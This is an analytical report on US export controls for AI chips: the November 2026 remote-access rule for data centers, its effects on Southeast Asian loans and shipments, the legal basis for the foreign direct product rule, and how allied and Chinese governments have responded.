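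The current limit is low but still allows substantial training runs. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The cluster's total TPP was 32.4 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. DeepSeek reported using about 2.79 million chip-hours, which would take about five months on 757 chips instead of two, if the smaller cluster ran equally well. A Chinese lab that accepted the longer training time could therefore use rented chips to train a model as good as V3, which came out in December 2024, without anyone needing a license. But it would fall far behind labs training on tens of thousands of chips.

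The threshold is also based on computing speed, regardless of how long the chips are rented. Renting 757 H100s for a year (6.6 million chip-hours) needs no license, but renting 1,000 for a day (24,000 chip-hours) does. A limit on total computing would fit the danger better, at least for training, but operators would have to keep a running count for each customer, whereas they can check the current limit by counting chips.

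### The case for the rule

BIS says it wants its rules on remote access to match its rules on shipping chips, and the argument for this is strong. If a model trained on 5,000 H100s could help design weapons, it doesn't much matter whether the chips are in Shanghai or Johor. Banning sales but allowing rentals also costs American companies some sales without depriving Chinese labs of much computing power.

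Loans stalled quickly after the announcement, which is some evidence that the gap was large. Banks would have had less reason to worry about a rule on Chinese tenants if few of their borrowers depended on those tenants.

A rule on big operators is also easier to enforce than a ban on smuggling. A data center with thousands of chips has a fixed location, lenders and a constant need for new hardware. BIS can threaten to cut off that hardware without catching anyone at a border.

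The best argument for leaving rentals unrestricted is that they gave Chinese labs a legal alternative to smuggling. A lab that could rent chips at the market price had little reason to pay a smuggler's markup. If BIS refuses most licenses, some of that demand will move to smuggled chips, which are already in China and which no American company or ally can switch off. The rule could therefore reduce the total computing power available to Chinese companies and still increase smuggling. Under case-by-case review, BIS could limit this by approving the less worrying rentals, but it hasn't said which ones it would approve.

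### Is "significant compute" clear?

The number is clear, but it is less clear what operators have to count toward it. BIS describes the control in one passage as covering a data center that supplies significant computing power to "an entity" based in China, and in another, to "companies" there. If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s in the same building, the total is 15.8 million TPP, but no startup has more than 1.6 million. A cautious operator will add them together.

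Linked data centers are harder to classify. Most cloud companies network their sites, move work between them and keep backup copies of data. Whether this makes the sites a "unified whole" is a matter of degree. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the way BIS adds up sites are key issues for companies to raise in comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

A customer can also rent 750 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This wouldn't help much with training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It works well for running a finished model, since each user's request can go to a different site. BIS says it wants to restrict both training and running advanced models, but the rule will be much more effective at restricting training.

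The recommender exemption may be the easiest to abuse. The same cluster can train a video recommender and then a language model, and its operator usually can't see what tenants are running. The operator could ask tenants for a signed statement, but BIS hasn't explained how to check one.

The new restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, and the data center can be in any foreign country. Even the press had trouble with the rule, which runs to 132 pages. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly described the restrictions as covering data centers in countries under arms embargoes.

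It may not help that BIS's licensing officers now have to apply a rule written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. According to Stan, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

### Can operators identify a customer's ultimate parent?

They usually can when it matters most. Few Chinese companies need thousands of AI chips, and every operator in Asia knows who owns TikTok.

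Smaller customers are harder to assess. A startup founded in Hangzhou may move its headquarters to Singapore while its engineers and investors stay in China. BIS requires operators to investigate any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, but the license requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered. An operator could do its checks properly, find that Chinese funds own 40 percent of a Singaporean customer, and still not know whether it needs a license.

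Resale causes more trouble because the control covers "direct or indirect access". An operator that rents 2,000 chips to a small cloud company therefore has to worry about who that company's customers are, though it has no contract with them and may never learn their names. As with sales to resellers, the operator is liable for what it had reason to know, and nobody has said how thoroughly it has to check.

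Banks may end up doing some of BIS's work of checking who uses the chips. Manoj Purush, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, expects that data centers may have to make customers disclose who is really using the computing power and report changes in ownership, 方 reports. Lenders care about this because a data center that loses access to chips may be unable to repay its loan. A bank with $500 million at stake can ask tougher questions than an inspector who visits once a year, although a front company could lie to both.

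### Does BIS have authority over services?

BIS probably can't control chip rental as a service. The Export Control Reform Act lets it control items and some activities of US persons, such as helping with nuclear weapons or foreign military intelligence, but ordinary cloud computing falls into neither category. The November 2026 rule avoids this limit by setting a condition on the chips. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

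BIS has a sound basis for controlling rentals of new chips. It has long refused to let exporters ship items for certain uses, and renting to a large Chinese customer is another such use.

The law is less clear for chips already abroad. A change of use can count as an in-country transfer, so the Tokyo operator arguably makes one when it switches from Japanese customers to Alibaba. The operator could reply that the chips have the same owner, sit in the same racks and are still used to earn rent. BIS has the stronger argument only if a court accepts that a customer's identity changes how the operator uses the chips.

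BIS's claim is weakest for an operator that has served Chinese customers since it opened. The operator bought its chips lawfully and has not changed how they are used, so it is hard to find a transfer that could need a license. This may be why BIS threatens these operators with "future export restrictions" rather than fines for continuing to serve those customers. BIS can refuse to license their next order whether or not it has any power over their current business, and that may be enough of a threat to companies that have to replace their chips every few years.

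### What the rule leaves open

Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule allows this because a chip that stays in the United States is never exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so BIS has nothing to license. A Chinese lab that loses its chips in Johor could in principle rent the same number in Texas.

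American data centers are at least subject to American courts, and the government could find other ways to stop a particular customer. But it is odd for a rule about remote access to leave out chips in the United States, and BIS can't easily close that gap without new powers. The Remote Access Security Act would grant those powers, because it covers a foreign person's remote use of a controlled chip wherever the chip is.

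### Were earlier rentals legal?

Morrison Foerster considers the rule's assertions about earlier data center projects open to dispute. Those assertions matter because an operator that broke the law in 2024 could face penalties even if it gets a license now.

Wiley says that US export controls did not bar such rentals before November 2026, which favors the operators. BIS calls the control "new", which also suggests that it did not exist earlier.

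The government's best case would probably involve a data center built for a single Chinese tenant. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply chips for companies based in China, wherever those companies operate. If ByteDance chose the chips, paid for them through a long lease and had sole access to them, it would look a lot like the real user. But the EAR defines an end user as the person who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and a tenant that uses chips remotely doesn't receive them. An operator could also cite the 2009 opinion, which BIS had not withdrawn. That defense would be much weaker if the operator had hidden its tenant's identity or let the chips leave the data center.

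### Halted shipments and stalled loans

The first effects went well beyond Chinese tenants. Nvidia halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the *Financial Times* reported on November 26. Dell and Super Micro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, but some pause was inevitable because sellers now needed licenses they didn't have.

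AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that one executive complained to the *Financial Times* that there was no guidance on how to apply. It also cites a CNBC report that more Nvidia chips have appeared on the resale market since the announcement. Nanos and colleagues say that operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell. If so, BIS should want to know who is buying the chips.

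Banks reacted even faster than Nvidia: by November 18, a day before the rule took effect, they had paused a $480 million loan for chips that ByteDance was going to use (The Business Times, *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*, 2026). A week later, Bloomberg counted four loans worth $7.8 billion that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, 2026).

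| Borrower | Loan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, owned by Bain Capital | $6.6 billion | Lenders postponed their checks |
| Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company | $480 million | Banks paused the loan and asked more questions |
| Digital Halo, backed by Partners Group | $372 million | One bank dropped out |
| A data center in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund withdrew |

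These details come from 中财网, which doesn't name its sources, but the four loans do add up to about $7.8 billion. The Bridge loan makes up 85 percent of the total, so "billions frozen" mostly means that one large loan is late. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal by the end of November.

Borrowers that may have no Chinese customers are also affected. Zankore, a new Indonesian cloud company backed by Nvidia and Nokia, arranged a $3.1 billion loan in September. Citigroup, ING, Natixis and UOB have since asked it whether it can legally buy its chips, according to 方. Qatar's Ooredoo owns 49 percent of Zankore. Zankore has no American parent, so it doesn't qualify for the exception, and its supplier needs a license simply because the chips are going to Southeast Asia.

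Lenders increasingly want to see a US license before they release money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). A borrower could therefore finish its building and still have to wait for BIS before it can buy the chips. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reported on December 7 that banks were delaying plans to share loans with other lenders because some borrowers might never get their licenses.

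The rule's total cost is unknown. Nanos and colleagues' figure of at least $11 billion measures suspicious trade, not the business the rule has delayed or cancelled, though readers could easily confuse the two because the figure comes right after a description of the halted shipments and loans. Trade statistics record goods that crossed a border, so they can't include a server that Dell never shipped or a loan that a bank never made.

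## On what legal ground does US law reach foreign-made chips?

US law controls foreign-made chips under the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress clearly meant to apply abroad. The best justification under international law is a country's right to protect its own security, but lawyers disagree about whether that right covers a chip that one foreign company makes abroad and sells to another.

### One chip and four kinds of American connection

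Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip powerful enough to fall under entry 3A090. A factory in Taiwan makes it with American equipment, and the Chinese company sells it to a Malaysian data center. The EAR could apply because of American goods, parts, tools or people.

Goods made in the United States stay subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) wherever they go. A Taiwanese chip factory that owns an American etching machine may therefore need a license to sell the machine secondhand to a company in China. This rule doesn't cover the chips the factory makes, because it makes them in Taiwan.

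The EAR also applies to foreign goods with enough American content. Under the *de minimis rule*, the seller works out:

US share = value of controlled US content ÷ price of the finished item

Only American content that would need a license for the destination counts toward the share. The item falls under the EAR if the share is above 25 percent, or above 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran. A $200,000 foreign-made machine with $30,000 worth of controlled American parts has a share of 15 percent, so the rule would cover it if it were shipped to Iran but not to most other countries. Some content has no minimum, including certain encryption technology, according to *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023). Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on data centers has no minimum either. The Chinese chip probably contains no American parts, and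 the machines that made it don't count as content, so the de minimis rule wouldn't cover it.

US law reaches foreign-made chips through the *foreign direct product rule* (FDPR), which applies to certain foreign goods made directly with American technology or software. It also applies to goods from a factory if the factory, or a major piece of its equipment, is itself a product of American technology. The goods need not contain American parts or ever enter the United States. BIS counts even testing equipment as essential to production, according to the law firm Wiley in *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*. Virtually all chip factories use some American technology (Dodge 2023, *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*), so this condition excludes hardly any chips.

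Not every item under the EAR needs a license, but the November 2026 rule requires one here because the buyer is in Malaysia and has no American parent. The Chinese company therefore needs the US government's permission to send the buyer a chip made in Taiwan.

The company may have needed a license even earlier. The October 2022 rule requires one to send technology for producing such chips out of China if a company headquartered there developed the technology with certain software subject to the EAR, according to Fenwick's *BIS Significantly Restricts Chinese Access to Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. Chip designers rely heavily on American design software, so the company may have broken the rules by emailing its design to Taiwan.

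The controls on *US persons* depend on who does the work. US persons include American citizens, permanent residents and companies organized under American law, wherever they are. They need a license to support advanced chip production in China. An American engineer would not need this license to work at the Taiwanese factory, but would if the factory were in Shanghai, even if every machine in it were Dutch or Japanese.

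### How the foreign direct product rule grew

The FDPR dates from 1959. Its original version is narrow and still in force, and BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out its three conditions. The American technology must be sensitive enough that BIS requires a written assurance from the recipient, the foreign product must itself be controlled for national security, and the destination must be in one of a few country groups. This stops a foreign company from using American blueprints to make a sensitive product and then selling it where an American company couldn't.

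In May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to chips and other products that Huawei designed and that foreign factories made for it with certain American technology or equipment. Huawei was already on the Entity List, but until then it could still have foreign factories make chips to its own designs. BIS said it wanted to "narrowly and strategically target" Huawei's chip supply, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Creates a Special "Direct Product" Rule for Huawei* (2020). Factories had 120 days to ship products already in production.

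Huawei could still buy standard chips that other companies had designed, so in August 2020 BIS dropped the condition about Huawei's designs. The rule now applied whenever Huawei was the buyer, the final user or any other party to the deal. It could even cover basic commercial products that anyone else in China could buy without a license. In 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei, and it no longer had to show that the drives were dangerous.

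BIS used the FDPR against whole countries for the first time in 2022, when it restricted sales to Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. It exempted allies that adopted similar controls.

The October 2022 computing version again covered products based on their performance. At first it applied to advanced chips and computers bound for China. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to every destination, and BIS kept that change when it rescinded most of the rest of the rule in November 2026. BIS also created a version for Chinese supercomputers, which can cover weaker parts based on how the buyer will use them, and another for 28 listed Chinese organizations.

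In December 2024 BIS added a version of the foreign direct product rule aimed at the machines that make chips. It reasoned in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that a China able to make its own advanced chips would not need to import them. The new version can cover a foreign-made machine because it contains a chip made with American technology, as nearly every modern machine does. BIS exempted shipments from some allies, including Japan.

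| Version | Foreign-made goods it covers | Buyers or destinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Goods controlled for national security | A few country groups |
| May 2020 | Goods based on Huawei's designs or technology | Huawei |
| August 2020 | Almost any goods made with the listed American technology | Any deal involving Huawei |
| October 2022, computing | Advanced chips and computers | China at first, now any country |
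| October 2022, supercomputers | Goods used in or for a supercomputer | Supercomputers in China |
| December 2024 | Certain chipmaking equipment | China and listed chip factories, with exemptions for some allies |

By October 2026 the regulations contained 11 versions, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026).

### When a country may regulate people abroad

International law limits what lawyers call *jurisdiction to prescribe*, which *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* defines as a state's authority to make law for people, property or conduct. The state needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates. The usual connections are:

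- *Territory*: the conduct happens inside the state's borders.
- *Nationality*: the person or company belongs to the state.
- *Protection*: the conduct threatens the state's security or another vital interest, as espionage and counterfeiting do.
- *Effects*: the conduct has direct, substantial and foreseeable effects inside the state. This ground is common in antitrust law but still disputed.

Most American chip controls easily meet this standard. The license requirement for a shipment leaving California rests on territory, even if the buyer is on the Entity List, and the controls on US persons rest on nationality. The basis for controlling reexports of American goods is less clear, because the goods have left American territory and the reseller may be foreign. The United States can at least argue that it let the goods leave on certain conditions.

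The Chinese-designed chip was never in the United States, and its designer, factory and buyer aren't American, so neither territory nor nationality gives the United States jurisdiction. Jurisdiction based on the sale's effects is also hard to justify. The sale could harm the United States if the data center trains a model for a Chinese customer and the model then helps design a weapon, but that harm is neither direct nor easy to foresee from one shipment.

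The remaining ground is protection, on which Voetelink and Dodge disagree. Voetelink argues that it can justify the FDPR in principle. China has a policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its military, so advanced chips sold to a Chinese company could help the army. But Voetelink also calls it "a big step" from espionage and counterfeiting to AI chips, and says the United States should explain better how each new version of the rule protects the country. Dodge thinks that none of the usual grounds fits and doubts that the origin of technology is a genuine connection.

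Dodge has the stronger case on the traditional law. The American Law Institute's summary of US foreign relations law, as European officials described it in 1982, limited the protective principle to acts that developed legal systems generally recognize as crimes, and selling a computer chip isn't one. Voetelink answers that the list of vital interests isn't closed. This is most persuasive for the computing version of the rule, which is limited to powerful chips. It is much less persuasive for the Huawei version, which Voetelink justifies by the risk that Huawei's network equipment could help China spy on Americans. That risk hardly explains a ban on selling hard drives to Huawei.

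### The Siberian pipeline dispute

The closest precedent dates from 1982, when European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. On June 22 the Reagan administration extended its controls on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. The extended controls also covered foreign products based on American technical data, even if the data had left the United States before the controls existed. This expanded the original foreign direct product rule (FDPR).

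America's allies protested. Peter Rees, Britain's trade minister, told Parliament in July that he had conveyed the government's "strong objection" to the American commerce secretary, according to Hansard (1982), the official record. In August the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, argued in its *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) that the controls violated international law because the United States was telling European companies what they could ship from Europe.

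The Community denied that having American shareholders makes a European company American. It cited a 1970 International Court of Justice judgment that emphasized where a company is incorporated and has its registered office. It also said that goods and technology "do not have any nationality", and cited courts in Hong Kong and Antwerp that had refused to recognize American jurisdiction over American goods after they arrived in another country.

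The European Community argued that the protective principle could not justify the controls, because the Reagan administration had based them on its foreign policy power instead of its separate national security power. It also argued that the pipeline had no direct effects in the United States. Finally, it accused the United States of hypocrisy, since American law restricted American companies from joining other countries' boycotts.

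A Dutch court soon heard a dispute over the American embargo. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, a French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. The seller, Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, refused to deliver because of the embargo, and the French company sued.

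On September 17, 1982, the court in The Hague ruled in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* that neither nationality, protection nor effects justified applying the American embargo to Sensor. It ordered the company to deliver, so Sensor could not obey both the Dutch court and the American government.

Neither side won the legal argument outright. The United States and its allies reached an agreement on trade with the Soviet Union, and Reagan lifted the pipeline controls on November 13, according to Voetelink. The United States did not have to admit that the controls had been illegal.

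BIS now cites national security to defend its expansions of the FDPR, a change that Voetelink suspects is a lesson from 1982. Its controls on US persons also avoid one of the old mistakes by covering a company's foreign branches but not subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

The allies' response has changed too. Dodge pointed out in 2023 that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had not protested against the FDPR, and that this matters because customary international law develops from what states do and accept. Voetelink warns against mistaking silence for consent. A government that relies on American chip tools or troops has reasons to keep quiet about a rule it considers illegal.

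### Consent, security and common practice

The United States can argue that foreign companies consent to its rules, because many sign contracts promising to follow US export law when they buy American technology, and companies that dislike the rules can buy their tools elsewhere. The European Community answered in 1982 that a company can't waive its own government's right to decide what happens on its territory by promising to obey American law. It is also hard to argue that a company consented if it bought its machines years before BIS changed the rules.

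A better version of the argument is that the United States doesn't have to sell chip tools to anyone, so it can refuse to supply a factory that makes chips for Huawei. Dodge accepts a similar argument for most American sanctions, because foreigners have no general right to do business with the United States. Few chip factories could manage without new American machines and spare parts, so the threat of losing them might by itself give BIS most of what it wants.

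But BIS also claims the power to fine foreign companies for what they do with machines they already own, and the Justice Department can prosecute them. The right to refuse future sales doesn't justify either power, so the access argument supports much of the pressure the FDPR puts on foreign companies, but not all of the law behind it.

BIS can also argue that the controls wouldn't work without the FDPR. American companies design most advanced AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them, so a rule limited to shipments from the United States would miss chips that go straight from Taiwan to China. This is a good practical argument, but as a legal argument it would justify too much, because almost any government could say that its controls would work better if they applied to other countries.

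Other countries' practice supports the US position most strongly on reexports. In 2023, several countries needed Germany's permission to send German-built Leopard tanks to Ukraine, and few people considered that requirement outrageous. The FDPR goes further, as if Germany claimed control over a South Korean tank because the factory used German machine tools. China has adopted similar rules, which makes the American practice look less unusual, although China also protests against the American version.

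Nobody is likely to settle the question in court. The United States withdrew from the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the World Trade Organization's appeals body has no judges because Washington blocks their appointment.

A foreign company has a slightly better chance in American courts. Dodge argues that the phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" in the main US sanctions law limits the government to what international law allows. A company could make the same argument about the Export Control Reform Act, which also uses the phrase. But judges usually defer to the government on national security, and Congress can override international law in American courts if it does so clearly. Voetelink thinks the FDPR is permissible under American law because Congress clearly intended it to apply abroad.

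### Huawei's Ascend chips

BIS made its broadest claim on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It said in a press release that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS soon reworded the statement to say that it was alerting companies to the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models.

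The guidance was more careful than the original press release. It relied on General Prohibition Ten of the EAR, which forbids people to buy, sell, use, finance or service an item under the EAR if they know it was involved in a violation. BIS said that Chinese chips powerful enough for entry 3A090 had probably been involved in one, and named three Ascend models, the 910B, 910C and 910D. Somebody had probably sent the design to a factory without a license, or used American tools to make the chips for Huawei without one. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test or analyze it.

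Suppose a Malaysian data center buys Ascend 910Cs from Huawei to serve Malaysian customers. It has no American owner and buys nothing from an American company, so territory, nationality and consent give the US no basis for jurisdiction over the purchase. The argument based on access to American chips applies only if the data center also wants to buy them.

BIS could compare the data center to someone who knowingly buys stolen goods. If nobody will buy chips made in violation of the rules, Huawei has less reason to make them. This is a reasonable argument for deterring the original violation, but it assumes there was a violation Malaysia should recognize. A factory that uses its own American machines to fill Huawei's order hasn't stolen anything under ordinary property law. Security is also a weak justification for punishing a data center that uses the chips to run, for example, a hospital's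 booking system.

The rewording corrected the first press release, which had presented a suspicion as a fact and left out the requirement that the user know about the violation. But the correction may not help users much. Under the knowledge standard, a company that has read BIS's guidance will find it hard to say that it had no reason to suspect the chips, and BIS can cite the guidance as evidence against a company that ignored it.

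### Foreign companies that listed firms half own

BIS also extended its restrictions to more companies in September 2025. Under the *affiliates rule*, restrictions on a listed company also apply to any foreign company in which it owns at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. BIS adds together the stakes of several listed companies when calculating ownership. The rule covers the Entity List, a list of military users, and some companies under Treasury sanctions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* (2025).

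The rule covers a German manufacturer if one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent. It doesn't cover the manufacturer if a single listed company owns 49 percent and thousands of small investors own the rest, even though that listed company probably has more control. A fixed percentage is easy to apply if the seller knows who the owners are, and it stops listed companies from escaping the rule as easily by setting up a new subsidiary, but it is also easy to avoid by selling a few shares.

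An American company that needs a license to sell to the German manufacturer has no complaint under international law, because the goods leave American territory. Nor is BIS claiming that the manufacturer is Chinese. The legal problem arises when a listed owner is also covered by one of the FDPR's company-specific versions. If that owner were Huawei, a Japanese supplier could need an American license to sell Japanese-made goods to the German company. The United States would be claiming jurisdiction based on the tools in the Japanese factory, and would be treating the sale as a security threat because Huawei owns shares in the buyer.

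The rule was in force for about six weeks before the US suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The Treasury secretary announced the suspension in a television interview on October 30, 2025, before the White House published the terms, according to ArentFox Schiff (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, without giving a reason. China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations by two months and linked the extension to the trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

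Trading away a security rule weakens the claim that the rule is necessary. If the United States can leave the affiliates rule suspended for 14 months in return for trade concessions, it will struggle to convince Germany or Japan that its security depends on applying the rule to their companies. The rule may still have had a security purpose, since governments also bargain over weapons, and some of the Chinese exports at stake in the truce matter to American defense companies.

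## How have other governments responded to the reach of US rules?

Most governments have complied with the US chip rules more than their public statements suggest. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment, and Malaysia and Singapore police part of the chip trade under local law. China has resisted the most, with laws that can punish a company for obeying US rules.

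### Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

Chip factories need some machines that American companies don't make. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Japan's Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron are also major suppliers. When the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, Chinese factories could still buy from these companies.

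*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch news site IO+, reports that the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China in 2019, under heavy US pressure. EUV machines are the most advanced type. Chinese factories bought ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. After talks with Washington, the Netherlands began requiring export licenses for the better DUV machines in September 2023. Japan had begun requiring them for 23 types of equipment that July.

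The Netherlands and Japan did not copy the American rules. They controlled exports from their own territory but did not claim authority over foreign machines made with Dutch or Japanese technology. Neither named China as the target, though Japan made exports easier to 42 friendly destinations and left China out. Unlike the United States, they declined to restrict their citizens' work for advanced Chinese factories, and ASML could keep servicing machines already in China.

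BIS then used the reach of its rules to get the Netherlands to control more equipment. In October 2023 it claimed authority over two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. It set the de minimis threshold for them at zero, but only if the exporting country had no control of its own. A year later the Dutch government introduced its own license requirement for both models, so ASML now applied to The Hague instead of Washington. In December 2024 BIS also exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its new foreign direct product rule on chipmaking equipment.

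### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would set a deadline for this kind of bargaining. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill would ban sales of DUV machines to all of China, restrict five Chinese chip companies by name, and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to the allies' machines.

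Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, offered a slower version in June. Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out these steps:

1. Within 90 days, the Commerce and State Departments identify the "key chokepoint" machines and the factories in China that make advanced chips.
2. Meanwhile, they ask allies to require licenses for those machines, for other supplies to those factories, and for servicing.
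3. After 240 days, they either certify to Congress that every ally has done so or impose US controls on equipment from those that haven't. Commerce can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. They can lift the US controls when an ally complies, but have to restore them within 60 days of finding that it has seriously weakened its own.

The US controls could cover a foreign machine that contains any amount of controlled American content, or a chip presumably made with American technology. The countrywide ban would spare existing factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies, such as the memory plants of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. The measure would expire after five years.

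The amendment also lets Commerce act indirectly, by restricting what foreign toolmakers do with essential American parts. This option is legally stronger because it relies on America's right to refuse to sell its own parts. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized BIS's enforcement gap, says the text in the December defense bill is softer than the original. But he says it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several important tools that China can now buy, Shepardson and Freifeld report.

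The Dutch government wants the US to drop the bill to curb ASML's exports. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Both remarks appear in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in publicizing them.

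The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, arranged to lobby in Washington on December 9 and 10, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He had some reason for hope, because Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the MATCH Act was too broad and might be delayed until the next year. But Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had just backed the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), and the defense bill released on December 8 included the MATCH Act.

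Dutch critics also complain of a double standard, because Washington has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The complaint is fair politically, but there is a reason to be stricter with machines than with chips, since a factory can use one lithography machine to make chips for many years.

### Local enforcement in Malaysia and Singapore

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone moving American AI chips out of or through Malaysia needs a Malaysian permit. The chips weren't on Malaysia's list of strategic goods, so the ministry relied on a catch-all section of the country's Strategic Trade Act. That section requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if it knows or has reason to suspect that someone will misuse the goods. Days earlier, the press had reported that Washington was drafting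 chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand.

Smugglers won't give 30 days' notice, but the rule makes failing to do so an offense under Malaysian law, so Malaysian officials can stop a shipment without enforcing an American law. The rule didn't satisfy the US government for long. Sixteen months later, BIS named Malaysia as one of the five countries whose AI chip imports generally need a US license.

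Singapore's government says it has no duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it won't tolerate companies using Singapore to deceive suppliers. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese citizen with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who the final users would be. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that the transactions were worth about $390 million.

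With a fraud charge, Singapore can prosecute someone for lying to an American supplier without accepting that American export law applies on its soil. But the charge is of little use if the supplier knows where the servers are going, because nobody has deceived it. That would be a problem in a case like Super Micro's, where prosecutors say people inside the supplier took part.

### Protests from countries facing limits

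The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier included the United States and 18 allies, and the bottom tier included China and other countries under arms embargoes. Most countries were in the middle tier, where BIS set a default cap of 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved companies could get more.

The middle tier included 17 of the EU's 27 members, among them Poland and Portugal. On the day the rule was announced, the European Commission said that it was concerned and that unlimited sales to the EU were in America's own economic and security interest. Its concern about the design was reasonable, because a Polish company could presumably rent chips in Germany, which had no cap. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later, but American chip companies had also lobbied against it, so the decision can't be attributed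 to European objections alone.

Singapore and Malaysia reacted more quietly to the November 2026 rule. Two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the details (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). The government also said it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). In Malaysia, the public request was for clearer guidance and help with licenses (The Star, *Clearer US chip rules sought*, 2026).

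The response was muted, although Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could "snuff out" Southeast Asia's data center boom. A government has little to gain from quarreling with the agency that grants export licenses when its companies are about to apply for hundreds of them. Some also see the pressure as useful. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) describes it as a chance to toughen local oversight and reports experts' warnings about the region's reputation.

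China objected to the rule on behalf of all countries. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", People's Daily Online reports. The US had published the rule just as President Trump was setting off to meet President Xi Jinping in China, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

### China's countermeasures

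China filed a complaint against the chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022 (case DS615). It argued that the controls broke rules against discriminating between members and restricting exports. The United States replied that the WTO is the wrong place to settle questions of national security. WTO cases begin with consultations between the two sides. Three years after filing, China still hadn't taken the next step of asking for a panel of judges. A win would have achieved little anyway, because the WTO's appeals body still had no members.

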